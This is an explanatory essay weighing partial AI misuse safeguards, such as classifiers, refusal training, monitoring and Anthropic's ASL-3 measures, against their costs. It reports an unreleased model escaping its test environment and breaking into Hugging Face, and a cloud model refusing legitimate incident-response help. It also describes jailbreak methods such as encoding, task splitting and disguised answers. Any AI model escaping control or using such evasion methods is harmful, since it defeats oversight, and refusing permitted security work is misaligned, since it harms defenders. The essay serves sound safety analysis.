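# Whether built-in safeguards in general-purpose AI models should be judged by the harms they fail to stop

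## What built-in safeguards do, and what makes one partial

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can carry out many kinds of task, from writing software to explaining a laboratory protocol. Many of its abilities are dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software so that the bank can repair it can also find that flaw for a thief. Developers therefore add built-in safeguards, which are measures in or around the model to prevent misuse. Each of these measures sometimes fails, and most address only some of the ways a person could use the model to do harm.

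People disagree about what follows from that. Some think a safeguard is worth having for the misuse it stops, some think its burden on legitimate users outweighs its benefits, and some think it should be judged only by the misuse it fails to stop. The debate gained a concrete case in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, suspended it three days later after a US export-control order, and restored it on July 1, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

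### The types of safeguard

The earliest step a developer can take is to filter the training data, which means removing material that would teach the model something dangerous, such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the tools range from simple keyword filters to machine-learning models that pick out subtler patterns. Because the same biology supports vaccine research, a thorough filter also damages the model's legitimate uses. A model can also piece together a dangerous capability from harmless material, and a user can paste the missing knowledge into the prompt. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that filtering may do more against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such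 as writing offensive text.

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. Developers collect requests the model should decline, pair them with suitable refusals, and train the model to imitate those refusals. Human raters then compare alternative answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Many developers also attack their own model, collect the attacks that worked, and train the model to resist them. Because the knowledge remains, anyone able to fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) can undo the refusals, sometimes with a few dozen examples, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Refusal training that goes too far makes the model decline ordinary medical questions.

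A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. To build one, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block, prepares training examples from those rules, and trains the classifier on them. The classifier typically outputs a probability, and the developer chooses how high it must be to trigger a block. Designs that cost less include asking a language model whether a text contains harmful content, or training a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the main model's internal calculations. Probes add almost no delay but generally need retraining for each new model version.

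When a classifier flags a request, the system can either refuse it or use fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses both. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright.

Developers also monitor use after the fact to catch what live checks miss, searching stored logs for patterns that no single message would reveal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one technique, hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together, so that an automated influence campaign shows up even when each request looks innocent. The developer can then warn the user or close the account. Monitoring cannot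 take back an answer already sent, and it requires the developer to keep records that users may not want kept.

Unlike the other measures, verified access loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic runs one such programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that reliable credential checks are complex and can keep legitimate users out.

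Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude Opus 5.5 which changes to a molecule from snake venom would make it lower blood pressure more strongly. A would-be poisoner might ask the same question, but such research can also lead to medicines. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

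In this example, the developer left toxicology in the training data. Without it, the model would have little to offer either of them. Classifiers check the student's message and everything else the model takes in, including uploaded files and search results. Opus 5.5's biology classifier covers dual-use areas that include toxicology and molecular design, so the system re-runs the question on Opus 5, displays a notice about the switch, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and may still decline if the question is worded as a request for something plainly dangerous. Later, monitoring may compare the question with the rest of the account's activity, where a string of questions about undetectable doses would stand out from ordinary coursework. If the student's laboratory does this kind of work every week, it can apply for the life-sciences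 programme to avoid many of the interruptions.

### Threat models, errors and jailbreaks

Whether that sequence counts as a success depends on whom the developer meant to stop. A threat model describes who might cause harm, what skill and resources they have, how they would do it and why. One example is a novice without laboratory training who intends mass murder and asks a chatbot for step-by-step help with a pathogen. Another is a state weapons programme with its own virologists, whom a safeguard that stops the novice may do very little to hinder. Developers use threat models to choose and test safeguards, since an attacker's skill and patience determine which measures the attacker can get round.

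Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request that the safeguard blocks or diverts, as with the student above. A false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. With a given classifier, the developer can usually reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other, and much of the research goes into classifiers that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

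Anthropic deliberately leans towards false positives. Along with harmful and doubtful requests, it blocks some that are probably harmless, and these form the safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and at first blocked almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though Fable 5 later answered it normally.

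The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the research, gives examples: writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that was rare in the training data, or breaking a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Many current models resist most of the familiar jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. With a wide margin, a narrow jailbreak may yield only harmless material that the classifier blocked as a precaution.

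### Two meanings of "partial"

People call a safeguard partial for two largely unrelated reasons. Its scope may exclude some threats, or it may fail against threats within that scope.

Gaps in scope are often intentional. A safeguard may address one kind of harm. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures, for example, concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Scope can differ even between sibling models. Biology questions trigger fallback on Opus 5.5 but not on Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable of dangerous biological work. A safeguard may also address one kind of attacker, as when a developer blocks users in sanctioned countries, which does nothing to stop domestic attackers. Or it may cover only one means of access. A classifier on a company's own servers has no effect on an open-weight model, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter it.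 Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Frontier Model Forum expects such gaps in biology, writing that "no single safeguard covers all risk vectors."

A safeguard can also fail within its scope, when the developer meant it to stop an attempt and it did not. This can happen because a jailbreak worked, the attacker spread the steps of a task over several accounts, or the classifier missed the attempt. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries at prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to get round safeguards, still succeeded about half the time, although the rate had been falling.

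Gaps in a safeguard's scope and failures within that scope need different remedies. Closing a gap takes another safeguard, inside or outside the model. A better cybersecurity classifier will not stop a biological attack, and a wider safety margin will not stop someone who has downloaded a different model. For failures within scope, developers can improve the existing safeguard or use defence in depth, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Deciding whether an incident is a gap or a failure requires a stated threat model. If a team of experts defeats a classifier after months of work, the classifier has failed only if its threat model included such teams. An attack like that is outside the scope of a classifier meant to stop only novices.

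### What a safeguard is worth, and compared with what

The value of a safeguard depends on the alternative. The simplest alternative is the same model without the safeguard, and for that comparison the net value is:

net value = A × s × (1 − w) × H − B × f × c

The left-hand product is the harm prevented, and the right-hand product is the loss from wrong blocks. The table uses invented values to show the arithmetic.

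| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| A | number of harmful attempts | 1,000 |
| s | share of them that the safeguard stops | 80% |
| w | share of those stopped who get equal help elsewhere | 50% |
| H | expected harm per attempt | $10,000 |
| B | number of harmless requests | 50 million |
| f | false-positive rate | 1% |
| c | cost of a wrong block | $5 |

Without the safeguard, 1,000 attempts cause an expected $10 million of harm. With it, 200 attempts still get through and cause $2 million. Of the 800 it stops, 400 go ahead with equal help from another source and cause $4 million. Total harm falls to $6 million, so the safeguard prevents $4 million. It also wrongly blocks 500,000 harmless requests at a cost of $2.5 million, which leaves a net value of $1.5 million. If the false-positive rate were 2%, that cost would double to $5 million and the net value would be minus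 $1 million.

The sum includes w because a block helps only if the attacker can't get equally good help elsewhere. Uplift is how much further an attacker gets with a model than with the other tools available, so an attacker with an equally good alternative gets zero uplift. Fallback to a weaker model affects both c and w. It lowers c because the student gets a weaker answer instead of none, but if the weaker model helps an attacker just as much, that attacker counts toward w.

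The formula is only a way to organize the quantities involved. Nobody can count A directly, because dual-use requests from attackers and from researchers can look identical. H is an average, and a very small chance of a catastrophe can dominate it. The formula also leaves out the computing power the safeguard uses and any attackers who give up before trying.

The formula leaves out the $2 million of harm that gets through, A × (1 − s) × H, because that harm would occur with or without the safeguard. Threats outside the safeguard's scope don't change its net value either. If there were another 1,000 attempts of a kind it does not touch, A would double to 2,000 and s would fall to 40%, so the number stopped would still be 800.

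Missed harm matters again when safeguards are judged against a fixed limit on risk. The test is then whether residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is below the limit. Residual risk is A × (1 − s) × H. In the example, it is $2 million, which is below a limit of $3 million but above a limit of $1 million, however much harm the safeguard has prevented. If the limit covers the additional 1,000 attempts, the missed harm is $12 million. Developers' safety frameworks use this kind of test. They set thresholds at which, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a company may pause deployment until its mitigations are sufficient. Some developers support the decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. However, according to the *International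 AI Safety Report 2026*, these frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative thresholds common in aviation and nuclear power.

Missed harm also counts when the alternative is not releasing the model. Without the model, some attackers would find equal help elsewhere. If the same share w applies to all attackers, half of the original 1,000 attempts still go ahead and cause $5 million of harm, against $6 million with a safeguarded release. The release therefore adds $1 million, or A × (1 − s) × (1 − w) × H. This is its marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible without it. In the example, release comes out ahead if legitimate users' gains from having the model exceed $3.5 million, the sum of this added harm and the $2.5 million that wrong blocks cost those users. Anthropic made a comparison of this kind, without figures, when it defended Fable 5's broad biology classifier,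 saying that holding the model back until the safeguards had improved would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

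## The case for a safeguard that stops only one threat

Defenders of narrow safeguards compare a guarded model with the same model unguarded, so they count blocking one dangerous use as a gain even if every other use stays open. They argue that some threats are far worse than others, and that stopping the worst lowers total harm even if the rest continue. They also argue that a safeguard's narrow scope limits its drawbacks, and that slowing an attacker down is useful even when it does not stop them.

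### Severity, cost and effort

An AI-written scam email may cost its victim some savings, while an engineered virus could spread and kill people far from where the attacker released it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives this potential to spread as one reason for focusing first on the risk of biological weapons. It also notes that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and widely available laboratory equipment have lowered some of the practical barriers that used to stop amateurs.

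Anthropic described such attacks as unlikely but very severe, and its evidence that a model would help with one is mixed. In its trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an unguarded Claude 4 model scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had fewer critical failures. A 2024 laboratory trial with eight participants found no benefit from Claude, but the tasks were basic and the internet-only group also did well. Some people do seem to be seeking this kind of help. The radio station WDBO reported in September 2026 that users whom Anthropic did not name had asked its models for help with work that might have produced a biological weapon.

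A safeguard that halves the biological risk prevents the same amount of harm even if fraud committed with the model doubles, because harms from separate threats add up. The benefit shrinks if blocked attackers switch to attacks the safeguard doesn't cover, or if the developer neglects its other protections because it has this one. Anthropic kept its existing refusal training and misuse detection when it added classifiers for biological weapons.

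A narrow safeguard blocks few legitimate users, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for help with the steps of making a weapon, and those who do can apply for an exemption. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a narrow scope probably also reduces the number of people trying to break the safeguard. Someone who only wants the model to write an explicit story gains nothing by getting round a biological-weapons classifier. All of this assumes that a classifier can separate dangerous requests from innocent ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that assumption because a model rarely sees the context that makes a request harmful.

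Slowing an attacker down matters most when the attack has many steps. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, modelled a weapons project as a chain of steps and gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one, based on the results of their most successful human tester. In the simplest such chain, where every step needs a detailed answer and the steps are independent, the chance of getting them all is 0.6% over ten steps and 0.004% over twenty. Sharma and colleagues offered their model only as an illustration, while the UK AI Security Institute has worked out an example safety case on a similar principle. In practice, the steps are unlikely to be independent, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on related ones. An attacker who finds a good jailbreak could therefore have a far higher chance of success than these figures.

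### What the ASL-3 measures cover

Anthropic applied this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. At the time, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, required stricter protections for more capable models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under the third tier, ASL-3. ASL-3 has one set of measures against theft of the model and another, the deployment measures, against misuse by its users. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

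The deployment measures target individuals or groups with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, who want to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But their central classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Anthropic also said the deployment measures are not meant to address harms unrelated to these weapons or to defend against jailbreaks that aren't universal. They are also not meant to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, though they may do so incidentally.

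These limits follow from Anthropic's view of how an amateur would use a model. It expects a weapons project to take weeks or months and dozens of questions. An amateur also can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally or makes the model less accurate is of little use. Anthropic therefore concentrates on what it calls highly effective universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in the field and leave the answers detailed and correct. It concedes that someone might get a good plan in one short session and carry it out alone. Anthropic thought this case less likely and so left it out of its main analysis, but admitted that it could not be confident.

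The policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company took this to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles along them. It rejected stricter readings, which would have required it to guard every route or stop every attempt, because the burdens would be out of proportion to the benefits.

Tests before launch show how narrow the target was. The classifiers blocked every prompt or answer from an internal trial about planning a biological attack, but only 65% of those from WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and 72% of those from a test of practical virology. Anthropic had not expected to block everything in the public sets, because they omit the most dangerous questions.

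Because Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, it added ways to find and fix them. It searches stored conversations for signs of jailbreaks, pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, and offers between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who report a universal jailbreak. It can then generate variations on a reported attack and retrain the classifier on them. Retraining this way on the earlier half of a collection of attacks cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%, but it also raised the share of harmless expert-level biology questions that the classifier flagged from 17.9% to 21.5%. A narrow safeguard can therefore have little effect on the average user and still place a heavy burden on the few people who work close to the forbidden subject.

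With all these measures in place, Anthropic expected publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. How much that would hinder attackers depends on how they behave. One day in ten over a three-month project is about nine days, which could be enough for someone who saves up dozens of questions. That person would still need to notice each new jailbreak before Anthropic fixed it, and would often get worse answers than an unguarded model's.

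Anthropic has since changed the policy around these measures and extended their scope. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and stopped organising its requirements around AI Safety Levels, but it kept the ASL-3 protections. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" them for chemical and biological weapons. It also plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, to hinder well-funded teams that might use a model in place of rare experts to design new weapons. In December 2025 Anthropic had also published a separate framework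 that covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's ASL-3 measures use Constitutional Classifiers, named after the constitution used to train them. The constitution lists content to block, such as instructions for purifying a restricted chemical, and content to allow, such as school chemistry and the properties of household products. The list of allowed content matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden material tends to block everything that resembles it.

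A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers for every category on both lists. Software translates and rewords these examples and disguises some with known jailbreak techniques, and another model generates new attacks. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text that contractors collected and trains the classifiers on the whole set. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

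The original design uses one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far, and y is 1 if the finished answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Training penalises the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate of y and the true value. In use, the system cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. The input classifier blocks messages that ask for an encoded reply, because the output classifier might not be able to read one.

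### Tests of the first generation

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Each received ten forbidden questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all of them. An answer passed if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, participants had submitted 113 reports. None contained passing answers to all ten questions, and nine contained passing answers to more than six. But the prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

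The better-known figures come from a later version that Anthropic built to refuse less. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the prompts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, which was too few to rule out chance. Running the model took 23.7% more compute. Sharma and colleagues noted that wrong refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions.

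The system that withstood the invited attackers was not the one with the low refusal rate, though the two results are often quoted together. A public challenge in February 2025 was a closer test of a usable version. People spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 of them got past the first question. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that the four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

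The challenge was in some ways easier for attackers than a real attack would be. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which an amateur could otherwise discover only by trying the instructions, and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week. But the classifiers Anthropic later put into service were smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests, and the company warned that they might therefore be easier to beat. The evidence supports the claim that classifiers turn a quick search for a jailbreak into days of skilled work, but it is weaker evidence of how long a motivated group would take against the system in actual use.

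### The next generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the original design. An attacker can scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long, harmless text, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble them. An attacker can also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looks harmless on its own. These methods usually make the model less capable. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74% to 49% and 32% respectively. The difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

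Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This made disguises easier to detect but raised the safeguard's computing cost by half. To reduce the cost, they had a smaller classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final version, a linear probe on the main model's internal calculations does the screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the two scores:

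final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier catch more attacks together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. This is a small-scale example of defence in depth. The table compares the four designs. A serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

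| Design | Serious breaks found | Computing cost of the safeguard (original = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 queries | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 queries | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 in 198,000 queries | 3.5 | 0.050% |

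Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much compute as running Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the first generation. The improvement in refusals, however, depends on the starting point. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the first published system's 0.38%, which is a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073%.

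The evidence of greater security is weaker because the counts are small. Testing found one serious break in the final system in 198,000 queries. At the original design's rate there would have been between three and four, and at the rate of the design just before the final one there would have been fewer than two. The result is encouraging, but luck could account for much of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty programme for the previous design had not produced one either, but experts outside the programme found several, using automated tools and considerable effort.

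### Brundage's parallel with model weights

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage makes a similar argument about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He concludes that developers should strongly protect some things some of the time, at the lowest possible cost, and that the weights of the most capable models are the best things to protect. He grants that attackers need to succeed only once and that no company could afford to secure everything, but he disagrees with people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from skilled state attackers, or that trying would slow research too much.

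His reasons are that weights are large and that few people need direct access to them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, so a data centre can make it hard to steal by limiting how fast data can leave. Even most of the researchers who use the model every day don't need direct access to its weights. But he expects that most algorithmic secrets would be too expensive to protect, because a person can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. He thinks protection succeeds if stealing the weights costs much more than re-creating them, even if theft remains possible. Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures are a plainer example of a defence that the strongest attackers might beat. They leave nation-state attackers out of scope, yet Anthropic still considered more than 100 new controls worth having against criminals, terrorists and less sophisticated spies.

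Brundage's reasoning about security also applies to misuse safeguards in two ways. First, how strong a safeguard needs to be depends on the attacker's alternatives. Stealing weights is pointless if re-creating them is cheaper, and a jailbreak is pointless if a textbook or another model gives the same help. Second, research can lower the costs of safeguards, as Brundage hoped it would for security and as it did for the classifiers.

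The parallel is weaker where it depends on the physical properties of weights. Limits on copying weights inconvenience a few employees, while a classifier checks every user, including scientists whose questions look like an attacker's. A dangerous answer may also be only a few paragraphs long, too short for any limit on the flow of data to keep it in. That makes it more like the algorithmic secrets that Brundage would mostly leave unprotected.

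Misuse safeguards have one advantage over weight security because a developer can fix a jailbreak but can't take back stolen weights. An attacker who needs help for months therefore has to keep finding new jailbreaks. This advantage depends on Anthropic's assumption that amateurs need prolonged help. If one good session is enough, a single jailbreak, like a single theft, does lasting damage. An expert who publishes a jailbreak also spares everyone else the effort of finding it, so the 33 hours measured in the public challenge are a barrier to amateurs only while successful attackers keep their methods private or report them to the developer.

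### When the developer chooses the threat

A developer that decides which threat its safeguard covers can choose the easiest one to block and then report success. Anthropic's conduct gives some grounds for this worry. The company wrote the ASL-3 standard, decided how to interpret it and kept the details of its threat models internal. It described the routes to harm that it left out as quite unlikely, but added that some would also be far harder to guard against. According to Anthropic's policy history (2026), the company also narrowed its security standard on May 14, 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders.

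Even so, a developer that wanted an easy target would be unlikely to choose biological weapons. Questions about them overlap with medicine and basic research, so it is hard to avoid blocking legitimate ones. When Anthropic set its goal, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. Other developers had reached a similar view of the threat. Anthropic found that by July 2025 all safety frameworks from leading AI companies mentioned biological risk. It also consulted outside specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its reason for secrecy is also sensible, because a published ranking of the most promising routes to a weapon could help someone choose one.

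The objection does not make blocking that one threat less valuable. A threat can be both easy to block and very severe, and a developer that finds one should block it. The problem arises when a company treats passing its own test as evidence that the whole model is safe. To judge that claim, outsiders would need to know whether an independent party would have ranked the threats the same way. While the threat models are secret, only a reviewer with inside access can tell them.

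Anthropic has a way to arrange such a review but has made limited use of it. Since April 2026, its policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, to request outside review of its risk reports. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and recommended that it do so next time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that report disclosed that the company had left its biological-weapons classifiers off for contractor chats from May 2025, when it first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. The public learned of the gap about four months after it ended.

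## The case that partial safeguards are not worth their cost

Some critics doubt that partial safeguards do enough good to justify the trouble they cause. They think developers and governments rely on safeguards far too much, though few want to abolish them altogether. They argue that a model usually can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, that blocks inconvenience honest users while attackers use other tools, and that the same effort would prevent more harm elsewhere.

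Two of these claims concern terms in the formula for a safeguard's net value. If a model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, either the false-positive rate f is high or s, the share of attempts it stops, is low. If attackers can easily switch tools, w, the share of them who get equal help elsewhere, is close to 100%. The claim about effort concerns what else people could have done with the same money and time, which the formula omits.

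### A model sees the request but not its purpose

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that whether a use of AI is harmful depends on context, such as who is asking and what that person will do with the answer. The model has only the information the user gives it, and an attacker can leave out whatever would reveal the plan. A harmful request and a harmless one can therefore be word for word the same, and a model that refuses one must refuse the other. Better training can't solve this, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart. Narayanan and Kapoor treat jailbreaks as a separate problem that developers might eventually fix, but an attacker whose request looks innocent doesn't need a jailbreak.

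Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or file. Their own small tests found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails for a particular person. But such an email can mention a deadline and ask the reader to click, just as many honest work emails do. The harm lies in a web page or attachment that the model isn't given, so a model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

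Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology and disinformation. They argue that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that a would-be bioterrorist's harder tasks are getting materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result. Most questions about those tasks concern synthetic biology in general, so a model could be guaranteed never to help only if it refused the whole field. A propagandist can mislead people with true statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Even a model that wrote only true statements could supply an accurate news summary, to which the propagandist could add misleading context.

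The argument overreaches in its biology example, because no partial safeguard is meant to make it certain that a model can't help a bioterrorist. A developer that only wants to slow weapons work can block the small set of requests that few innocent people make and leave the rest of bioengineering alone. Anthropic's tests suggest that this is partly possible, since its classifiers caught the prompts about planning an attack but also flagged many harmless expert-level questions. The text of a request evidently contains some of the information a classifier needs, but not enough to prevent many mistakes on borderline requests. The near-total block on biology at Fable 5's launch is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

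Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model needs no context to refuse, and they say much the same of copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as well, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. They added that refusing all nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. They thus concede that a safeguard can ignore context and still be worth having if its wrong refusals do little harm compared with the harm it prevents. Developers therefore have to decide this separately for each kind of misuse.

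They recommend putting most defences where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which help whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also recommend assessing marginal risk, which their 2024 essay rated for open models as low for finding software flaws automatically and substantial for making intimate images without consent. They think red teaming, in which testers attack a model to learn how it could be misused, should serve mainly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer that builds the best hacking tools it can may find a danger that it can't remove and would have to disclose.

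Narayanan and Kapoor also favour searching past use for signs of abuse. They consider this far easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an account may contain hundreds of queries and an attack that has already happened can show what those queries were for. But developers such as Anthropic already search past use as one of their built-in safeguards. The argument about context therefore counts mainly against refusals and classifiers that judge one conversation at a time, and much less against monitoring.

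In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law and policy, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with a number of their points but held that safety is sometimes a property of the model, meaning that the model is sometimes a sensible place to intervene. Other interventions belong in the surrounding system or in the setting where people use it. He wrote that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other are not helpful.

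The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where the information needed to judge a request is, while O'Keefe asks where someone can usefully act. A speed limiter in a van prevents some crashes without any information about why the driver is hurrying. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar division from the point of view of safety engineering. Engineers traditionally work on "downstream" safety, assessing a system where people will use it, so an assessment of a self-driving car covers road layouts, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier AI typically concerns "upstream" safety, which looks at what a model might do in any setting, such as explaining how to make a bomb. A refusal to explain bomb-making and an email scanner can operate at the same time, so the practical disagreement is about how much to expect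 from each.

Requests are hardest to judge without context in cybersecurity. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported on findings about Fable 5 that Amazon had flagged. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on a jailbreak that let the model write proofs of concept, small programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams often use these to understand and repair flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, said that she had seen a copy of the findings and that the prompts were designed to support defensive work. She was criticising the government's action against Anthropic, not safeguards as such. Still, she and Amazon disagreed about whether the findings showed ordinary defence or a broken safeguard, and a classifier has less context than either of them. Verified access can supply some of that context, since a checked identity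 is harder to fake than a claim in a prompt.

### Who bears the burden

Security specialists also argue that safeguards burden the wrong people. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research arm, uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction that arises when guardrails meant for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. A model might refuse to unscramble malware or explain a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The analyst then has to do the work by hand, and during an attack the lost time helps the attacker.

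Talos's main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased model that OpenAI was testing without its guardrails escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused, and the company lost time switching to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Talos points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models and that most organisations couldn't have switched at short notice. But the incident is awkward evidence against safeguards, because the model that carried out the attack was running without them.

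Talos argues that attackers escape the penalty because they can pick an open-weight model with few restrictions or strip the safety training out of another one. It reports that state-sponsored groups banned by AI companies moved to models on their own machines. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly writes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that a free and open model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cannot have guardrails at all. That is slightly too strong, since developers can train an open-weight model to refuse requests, though users can undo the training.

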